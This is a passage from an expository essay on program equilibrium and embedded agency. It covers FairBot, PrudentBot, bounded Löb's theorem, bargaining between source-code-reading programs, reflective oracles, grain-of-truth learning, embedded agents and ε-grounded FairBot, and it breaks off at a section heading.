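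The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

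The two FairBots cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "PA proves".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the second does. So □B → A.
2. For the same reason, □A → B.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
4. Put these together. If PA proves "A and B", then A and B are both true. PA can prove this itself, from the texts of the two programs.
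5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

FairBot is very similar to program N, which runs its opponent and copies the result. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes for two copies of N, but the copies never finish running each other. Two FairBots cooperate exactly when PA *proves* that they do, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists, so mutual defection is no longer a solution. FairBots also avoid the endless simulation, because a short proof can refer to the opponent's whole search without carrying it out.

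Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here only because FairBot searches for proofs of cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot. The proof is the same as for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

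Two FairBots need not share source code, a programming language or even a set of axioms. Barasz and colleagues require only a common core, a theory in which the argument above works and whose theorems both programs can prove. The core must also prove that both programs' theories contain it. Without a common core, steps 1 and 2 concern different kinds of proof and don't combine.

Two FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. But a FairBot with a false axiom can be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. The opponent always defects, but a FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can prove that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

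### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

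The second condition uses a stronger theory because PrudentBot has to recognise programs that defect when a proof search fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, but ruling out a proof that it cooperates requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, whereas PA+1 has it as an axiom.

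FairBot therefore meets PrudentBot's second condition, and PA can verify this. Each bot then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, but they wouldn't if both conditions used the same theory. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

In the table below, C means cooperate and D means defect, with the row program's move listed first. The last column is the row program's total payoff from its four games.

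| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D | 11 |
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 6 |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D | 7 |

Barasz and colleagues argue that it treats a program too much like a person to see virtue in the fact that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so one could describe it as a CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

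These replies justify defecting against CooperateBot, but PrudentBot's test also makes it defect against other programs. Consider a program that cooperates with DefectBot and treats everyone else as FairBot would. It fails PrudentBot's second condition, so PrudentBot defects. The program finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1. FairBot would get 3 against this program.

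### Working out who cooperates

All four programs in the table are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, after modal logic, which includes the logic of the □ symbol. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. Text-comparing programs are not modal agents, because they can treat two programs differently even when those programs provably always make the same moves.

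In a modal agent's rule, every mention of the opponent's move is inside a □. Known theorems of modal logic imply that a circular definition of this kind has exactly one solution. One can find it by calculating the moves at a series of levels, without searching for proofs. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at all lower levels. The moves eventually stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents make.

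| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

At level 0 even contradictions count as provable, so the axiom that PA is consistent is false there. A statement provable in PA+1 therefore only has to be true from level 1 upwards, so FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test even though it cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 1 as well, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from level 2 upwards.

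Two of the authors wrote a program that calculates such outcomes. Critch and colleagues describe it as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

### No modal agent is best

PrudentBot's action has to depend on how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent whose action depends only on how its opponent treats the agent itself can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too. Because the agent's rule depends only on its opponent's move toward it, the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

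No program can do best against every opponent either, since for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Considering only modal agents doesn't solve this. If two of them behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

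A modal agent can also be safe from every other modal agent but still be exploited by other kinds of program. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot always makes the same moves as FairBot, and modal agents respond only to moves, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that checks its opponent's text can cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot.

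Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one might expect. They admit they have no formal version of this argument.

Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. Let PA+K be PA with K consistency axioms added in turn, each stating that the theory before it is consistent. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is consistent, but only a stronger theory can prove this. Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, including FairBot and PrudentBot, fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. WaitFairBot is artificial, but any program that cooperates only after some other search has failed may cause the same difficulty, because PA may be unable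 to prove that the search fails.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined so far, can't run on a computer, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs before defecting. A practical version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of up to k characters. Barasz and colleagues assumed that a suitable version of Löb's theorem would apply to FairBotₖ, but the original theorem does not.

□ₖP means that P has a proof of at most k characters. For any fixed k, PA can prove □ₖP → P for every statement P, including 0 = 1, because there are only finitely many texts of at most k characters to check. If Löb's theorem still held with □ replaced by □ₖ, PA would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

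Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem avoids this by covering all values of k at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch expects that in realistic proof systems, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

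The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log₂ k binary digits. Adapting a general proof about all numbers to one particular k adds only those digits and a fixed number of characters. For example, if k is 10¹⁰⁰, its 333 binary digits take up almost none of a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

We follow the earlier proof of Löb's theorem but also track the lengths of proofs. We choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k but sufficiently more slowly than f(k). We then construct a sentence L(k) that is provably equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

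1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The theory can then verify that fact in a proof that is not too much longer.
2. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k, this has fewer than f(k) characters.
3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So for large k, if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k).
4. This is equivalent to L(k), so the theory has proved L(k) for all large k.
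5. The proof in step 4 has a fixed length. Adapting it to a particular large k gives a proof of L(k) with at most g(k) characters.
6. From steps 3 and 5, p(k) follows.

For FairBotₖ, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. The assumption holds because FairBotₖ cooperates whenever it finds a proof of p(k). Two copies therefore cooperate if k is large enough, though the theorem does not give the threshold.

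Critch extends this to programs with different source code and different limits on their proof searches. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will, and must search further when its opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are high enough.

When the limit is too low, FairBotₖ defects, which is at least safe, but CupodBot cooperates and can be exploited. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot can't prove that DefectBot defects, so DefectBot exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot would find the proof and defect.

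The programs in these papers check texts in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If both programs start with the right proof, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmers then need to know roughly what the opponent will look like, and Critch and colleagues accept that allowing for more varied opponents makes verification slower.

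Barasz and colleagues claim that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical, and they stress how artificial a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful about human institutions. They imagine two organisations that will each cooperate once they know the other will. After inspecting each other thoroughly, the organisations sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. This prediction is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. However, an organisation can believe the statement and still decide to defect, whereas FairBot has to act on a proof once it finds one.

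### Proving that a search will fail

In some games, a program needs to prove that its opponent's search will fail, and the bounded theorem doesn't directly help with that. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem, though they thought it might be easy. They also left open what happens when FairBotₖ plays CupodBotₖ.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) solves the FairBotₖ problem for a specific proof system. The system's axioms assign the code 0 to one move and 1 to the other, without specifying which. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBotₖ searches for a proof that CupodBotₖ cooperates, and CupodBotₖ searches for a proof that FairBotₖ defects. The swap turns each of these statements into the other, so both searches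 succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBotₖ would defect even though FairBotₖ had proved that CupodBotₖ cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBotₖ defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates for every k.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an exercise by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The program defects against CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot never defects. The original answer was that it cooperates. To see why it defects, suppose it had a proof that it defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" would follow, because the first half is false, and the program would defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, when the limit is high enough, the program therefore proves that it will defect, and does so. This is a spurious counterfactual like the one that misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

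To avoid such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Some games are still undecided, and the team traces these to the single question of whether the system can prove in at most k characters that a given false statement has no proof of at most k characters.

### Dividing ten dollars

FairBot never compares payoffs. Its programmer has already chosen mutual cooperation as the outcome to look for, which is reasonable in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In other games, two programmers may want different outcomes.

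Suppose Ann and Bob play the game that Slepnev's human played against a machine, in which players get the dollars they ask for only if their requests add up to 10 or less. This time, each player submits a program that can read the other program's text. Ann's program asks for 6 if it can prove that Bob's will ask for 4 or less, and otherwise asks for 10. Bob's asks for 4 if it can prove that Ann's will ask for 6 or less, and otherwise asks for 10. Each request depends on a proof about the other, as with two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem Ann gets $6 and Bob gets $4.

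Now suppose Bob holds out for 6 as well. His program will ask for either 6 or 10, so Ann's can't prove that it will ask for 4 or less. Bob's program has the same problem with Ann's. Both ask for 10, and neither player gets anything. Ann's payoff comes first in this table:

| | Bob holds out for 6 | Bob settles for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann holds out for 6** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann settles for 4** | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |

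If Bob holds out, Ann should settle, but if he settles, she should hold out. If both settle, they leave $2 unclaimed.

Ann and Bob may not settle on an even split, even though it seems the natural compromise. Suppose Ann's program asks for $5 against a copy of itself and makes the best reply to any other request it can predict. Bob can then copy the human's strategy and submit a program that always asks for $9, which gets him $9 instead of $5. Ann could prevent this by refusing to accept less than $5, but then she gets nothing if Bob won't change his program. They may also honestly disagree about what split is fair if the game is asymmetric, for instance because Bob needs the money more.

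Ann's program could accept several splits and try them in order, but then she and Bob would each have a reason to put their own favourite first. It is also hard to prove what such programs will do, because each later search depends on an earlier one failing. For a game with three moves, Critch and colleagues describe a similar program that looks first for mutual cooperation and then, if that fails, for a worse outcome. They leave open how to build a version with bounded searches.

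Barasz and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't solve bargaining problems. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) offers a partial remedy. If the players are transparent enough to each other, it is plausibly in each one's interest to use a strategy that guarantees everybody at least the value of their least preferred deal. If $4 is the least that either Ann or Bob would get from any deal, such strategies would guarantee each of them at least $4, even if both wanted $6. They would still have to settle who gets the other $2.

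## From 2015: randomised self-prediction with reflective oracles

FairBot's predictions are always definite, because it either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or doesn't. In some games, such as matching pennies, no definite prediction can be right. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the first is going to play heads and the second predicts this, the second will play tails. But if the first predicts that, it will play tails too.

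Game theorists usually let the players randomise, and then each plays heads half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object that this treats players as special. A theorist has to list the players before analysing the game, although in the real world a player is an ordinary physical object, like a rock or a cloud. They wanted an agent that models its whole environment as one program, without being told which parts are other agents.

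Such an agent must predict an environment that may contain something that predicts the agent. If each predicts the other by running it, neither finishes, as with program N. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't solve the problem, because a program with one can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict other programs that have one.

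### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A reflective oracle, O, answers questions about programs that may themselves consult O. These programs can also toss coins. Take a program M that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The question (M, p) asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. O must obey three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, O answers 1.
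- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random in any proportion.

O's answers are independent of each other, even when two programs send it the same query. Its probability of answering 1 to each query therefore describes it completely.

Let C be a program that queries O on (C, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the result. Kleene's recursion theorem allows C to refer to its own code. Let q be the probability that O returns 1. Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

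1. Suppose 1 − q is above 1/2. Then O must answer 1, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is not above 1/2.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 1/2. Then O must answer 0, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is not below 1/2.
3. So 1 − q is exactly 1/2. O answers at random with equal chances, which the third rule allows.

C is a version of the liar paradox, and an oracle that gave only definite answers would always be wrong about it. The chances needn't be even. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, then by the same argument C would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so O would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

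C learns nothing about what it will do from O's random answer, but O's answers at other thresholds are still useful. O always answers 1 when asked whether the original C outputs 1 with a probability above 0.4, and always answers 0 when the threshold is 0.6. Anyone who can query O can therefore learn that C is unpredictable and roughly how likely it is to output 1.

### Why such an oracle exists

O has to obey the rules for every program at once, and changing its answer to one question can change what many programs do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by working with two infinite lists. One gives the probability that O answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. They take any pair of lists and revise it:

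- For each question (M, p), they compare M's listed probability with p. If it is higher, the new probability that O answers 1 is 1, and if it is lower, the new probability is 0. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- For each program, they look only at its next step. If the step is an ordinary calculation, the program gets the listed probability of the program that remains to be run. If the step is a coin toss, it gets the average of the two possible continuations. If it consults O, it gets a similar average, weighted by O's listed probability of each answer. If the program has halted, its output settles the matter.

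A reflective oracle is a pair of lists that the revision can leave unchanged, which makes it a fixed point. Such a pair exists because the revision may set O's answer freely in a tie. Otherwise, O's answer about C would jump from 0 to 1 as C's probability passed 1/2, and the revision would skip the only consistent value. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 in a tie lets the revision meet the conditions of an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Nash used Kakutani's original theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria.

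The proof also covers programs that may run forever. In that case O must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. Otherwise its answer is unconstrained, so O's answer about a program that never halts may tell us nothing about that program.

### Maximising expected utility with one question

Suppose an agent must choose between options 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the environment with the agent's output replaced by a, and let u be the utility of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can't estimate expected utilities by running W many times, because W may contain other agents doing the same. Fallenstein and colleagues define a comparison program E instead. E runs W(1) and W(0) once each and then outputs 1 with probability

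(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when option 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks O the question (E, 1/2) instead of running E, and takes the option O answers with. For example, if option 0 pays $20 and option 1 pays $15, dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so O answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more options can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

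The agent always halts because it makes only one query to the oracle. Any environment program that contains such agents can therefore run them safely, which removes the regress.

When several of these agents interact, each one's W contains the others. O's rules require each agent to take the better option whenever one is better, given the probabilities of the others' actions. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the second player were more likely to play heads than tails, O's rules would make the first play heads for certain. The second would then have to play tails for certain, contradicting the assumption. The other possibilities fail in the same way, so each plays heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.

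An even mixture seemed fragile earlier because an indifferent agent has no reason to randomise in the right proportion. Here the agent follows O's answer instead of choosing the proportion itself, and O's rules allow only the right proportion. Fallenstein and colleagues compare these rules to a form of ratifiability.

Conversely, any method for finding a Nash equilibrium can be used to find suitable answers for O to certain finite sets of questions. The questions must be about programs that consult O only a limited number of times, and only with questions from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. The game has one main player for each question and some extra players to keep the probabilities consistent.

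### The outcome depends on the oracle

These agents predict each other perfectly, but they still defect against copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, divided by 4 to fit the scale, cooperating is worth 3c/4 and defecting is worth (1 + 3c)/4, where c is the probability that the opponent cooperates. If option 1 is cooperating, E outputs 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8 whatever c is, so O always answers "defect".

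It makes no difference if the opponent runs exactly the same program. W replaces the agent's output and leaves the copy's output unchanged, which is how a causal decision theorist reasons. An agent with a reflective oracle can predict exactly what its copy will do, but unlike Slepnev's proof-searching agent, it ignores the connection between their choices when it compares its options.

In games with several equilibria, the outcome also depends on O. Suppose program N consults O instead of running its opponent, and cooperates if O answers 1 when asked whether the opponent cooperates with a probability above 1/2. When two copies of N play each other, O may always answer 1, so that both cooperate, or always answer 0, so that both defect. It may also answer 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. The definition of a reflective oracle allows all three and doesn't favour any of them. For two FairBots,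 by contrast, Löb's theorem left cooperation as the only solution.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game like those above, some reflective oracle leads the agents to it. When Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together, one oracle sends them both to Bach and another to Stravinsky. Assuming only that they have a reflective oracle doesn't determine where they go, so whoever specifies the oracle chooses the outcome for them.

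They must also have the same oracle. If Ann consults an oracle that favours Bach and Bob consults one that favours Stravinsky, each will go to their own favourite and expect to find the other there. The shared oracle replaces the talking or conventions that people use to coordinate, and the theory doesn't explain how two separately built agents would come to share one.

### Approximating the oracle

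No ordinary program can replace O. Suppose one could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to any question. Then we could write a program D that makes this calculation for the question (D, 1/2), outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. D uses no randomness, so it always gives the same output, and O must always give the matching answer. The calculation is accurate enough to show which answer O gives, so D outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. C avoids this contradiction because it receives only a single random answer from O, whereas D would use the probability that O answers 1.

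*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that a program can still approach a reflective oracle. At stage k, the algorithm gives each of the first k questions a provisional probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs their programs for k steps and checks whether the probabilities already break any of the rules. If they don't, it adds the next question and uses finer probabilities. If no choice works, it goes back and revises earlier ones. Each stage has finitely many choices, so the algorithm revises each one only finitely often, and the probabilities converge to those of a reflective oracle.

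This makes the oracle "limit computable". A provisional answer will be close to the correct one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has. An agent with a deadline may therefore act on an answer that the algorithm will later reverse.

### The grain of truth problem

So far the agents have known their environment. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how the others behave. The players repeat a known game forever. Each starts with probabilities for the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. If each player gives some positive probability to the others' actual strategies, they will eventually play something very close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a "grain of truth".

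The condition is hard to meet because the others are learning too. Their strategies are best responses to their own beliefs, so the set of strategies that a player considers must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Small sets that meet the condition are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the one that never defects first. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the set. Two players with such beliefs end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

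But Leike and colleagues point out that the example no longer works if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, because the best response may no longer be in the set. Adding the missing response would change the beliefs of players who took it into account, and therefore their best responses, which might also be missing. The set has to be a fixed point of this process, and several theorems ruled out fixed points with various desirable properties.

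Leike and colleagues use the set of all programs that can consult a given reflective oracle. An agent that starts with a suitable prior over environments of this kind meets the condition for three reasons:

1. The agent's overall prediction is an average over all these environments, weighted by their current probabilities. A program with access to O can calculate it. Some of the programs never produce an output, and O's freedom to answer as it likes about them fills in the missing probabilities consistently.
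2. The best policy given this prediction is also within reach of such a program. It compares two actions with one question to O, as the agent with program E does, and may act at random if they are tied.
3. The agent's own policy is therefore in the set. So are environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

The set includes every ordinary computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat. By contrast, AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers only the environments that an ordinary program could generate. No ordinary program can run AIXI, so AIXI does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

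A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by using the other's pattern. But each strongly believed from the start that departing from its own pattern would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries it.

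This can't happen to agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. Its actions therefore vary enough to correct dogmatic beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that when all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. The agents may still not learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

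*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. The team, which includes two of the 2016 authors, acknowledges that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. The new paper proves one and also shows that mixed equilibria arise among players whose theory never requires them to randomise.

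The other extension concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues described in 2023. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour. It picks the action that looks best if it behaves as predicted afterwards, so it doesn't have to plan far ahead. These choices can improve on the behaviour it predicted, and the agent learns to predict these improvements too. For this to work, the agent's actual policy must be among those it considers. Catt and colleagues hadn't shown how to arrange that, but Wyeth and colleagues do so with a reflective oracle.

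### Treating one's own action as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about a copy of itself from its own choices. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their "embedded" agent's hypotheses are about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent acts as well as how everything else responds. After history h, the agent predicts that action a will lead to observation e with probability

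ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The sum runs over universes λ, where λ(e | h, a) is the probability of e in that universe and w(λ | h, a) is the weight the agent gives the universe after taking its own action into account. An ordinary Bayesian agent would leave the action out of the weights. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, two players' simultaneous moves do not influence each other in any universe. The moves are connected only because the agent is unsure which universe it is in and its own move is evidence about which one.

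The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities, so it follows evidential decision theory and would stay in Damascus. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, choose this theory for two reasons. It allows new forms of cooperation, and conditional probabilities are easier to get than causal ones from current AI models, which also predict actions and observations together.

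How far such an agent departs from an ordinary one depends on its prior. For a universe made up of a policy π and an environment ν, Meulemans and colleagues define the degree of functional similarity as

S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where the w's are prior probabilities. If S is zero for every universe, the agent treats its own policy as irrelevant to the rest of the world and behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. S is positive when a policy and an environment go together more often than chance would suggest, for instance because the environment contains another copy of the same AI model. They prove that S is positive on average for a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. One program used twice takes less space to describe than two different programs.

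### When two copies cooperate

Two embedded agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 3, and cooperating with a defector 0. They care only about the current round, so later retaliation doesn't matter to them. The agents are exact copies of each other, but neither knows this. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from a list of deterministic policies.

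Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the list defects for k rounds when its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

β = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

It rises with each round because two copies always match, whereas two independent policies match only by coincidence. Let c be the probability that an independent opponent will cooperate next. Cooperating is then worth 2(β + (1 − β)c), and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − β)c. Cooperating is therefore better when β exceeds one half, which is the same as the condition that Meulemans and colleagues give, α > mₖ/(1 + mₖ). With α = 0.2 and some made-up values of mₖ, the game might go like this:

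| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

Both agents have the same prior and see the same history, so they switch in the same round. After that they cooperate forever, because each further round of matching moves raises the probability they assign to facing a copy.

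If policies that would go on defecting forever had a prior probability of 0.3, however, β could never rise above 0.46, and the agents would never cooperate. They are exact copies in both cases, so the prior decides the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason for designers to build in such a prior, but an agent that starts with a low α will not learn to cooperate. A high α is not very dangerous in this example. An impostor could match the agent's moves until the agent started to cooperate, and then defect, but one mismatch would refute the hypothesis that they were copies, and the agent would lose only that round.

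### What the agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues call the outcome of such learning a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, with its own actions counted as evidence, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to this equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, provided every player sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs. They prove only a weaker version for more general settings, where the players see different things or have to learn the payoffs.

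One of the theorem's two assumptions about beliefs is a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent gives every possible history some positive probability, including histories in which it does things it will never do. Without this assumption, the agent could have the same problem as Benson-Tilsen's self-knowing agent.

The other assumption is a grain of truth, which is harder to satisfy here than in Kalai and Lehrer's setting. The truth the agent must consider now includes its own policy, which depends on its prior. If the designers change the prior to include the universe the agent is in, they may change which universe that is. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions: reflective oracles and a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can consistently consider universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists.

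Even when both assumptions hold, the equilibrium only requires the agents to be right about what happens, not about what would happen if they acted differently. It therefore allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as does Spohn's dependency equilibrium, on which it builds.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all the agents use the same probabilities for how they might be related when they evaluate departures from their policies. These probabilities come from outside, for instance from known genetic kinship or from a rule that a system must train against itself. If they favour universes in which the players match, mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium. But the agents converge to an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions, because in ordinary play two agents that always cooperate never find out what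 would have happened if one had defected.

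## From 2019: agents that simulate each other, and agents that learn

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but an ordinary program can borrow its use of randomness. Program N, which runs its opponent and copies the result, never finishes against a copy of itself. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld published a version that does. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, follows two instructions, where ε is a small probability such as 0.05:

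1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and make the same move.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the idea as an instantaneous tit-for-tat, because the program copies a simulated move instead of one from an earlier round.

Suppose two copies play each other. The first simulates the second with probability 1 − ε, that simulation starts another with the same probability, and so on. The chance that the chain contains at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains 1/ε runs, counting the first copy's own. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains contain 100 or more simulations. The last run cooperates outright, and each earlier run copies the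 move of the run it started, so two copies always cooperate.

If x is the probability that a copy cooperates, then x = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the only solution is x = 1. This rules out mutual defection, which was also consistent for two copies of N.

The same trick gives an answer for the copier and the contrarian, which had no consistent pair of moves. If the contrarian runs ε-grounded FairBot and does the opposite, the computation ends, and FairBot cooperates with a probability x that satisfies x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), so x = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.05, x is about 0.51, so each program's move is close to a coin toss.

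### What an opponent gains by defecting

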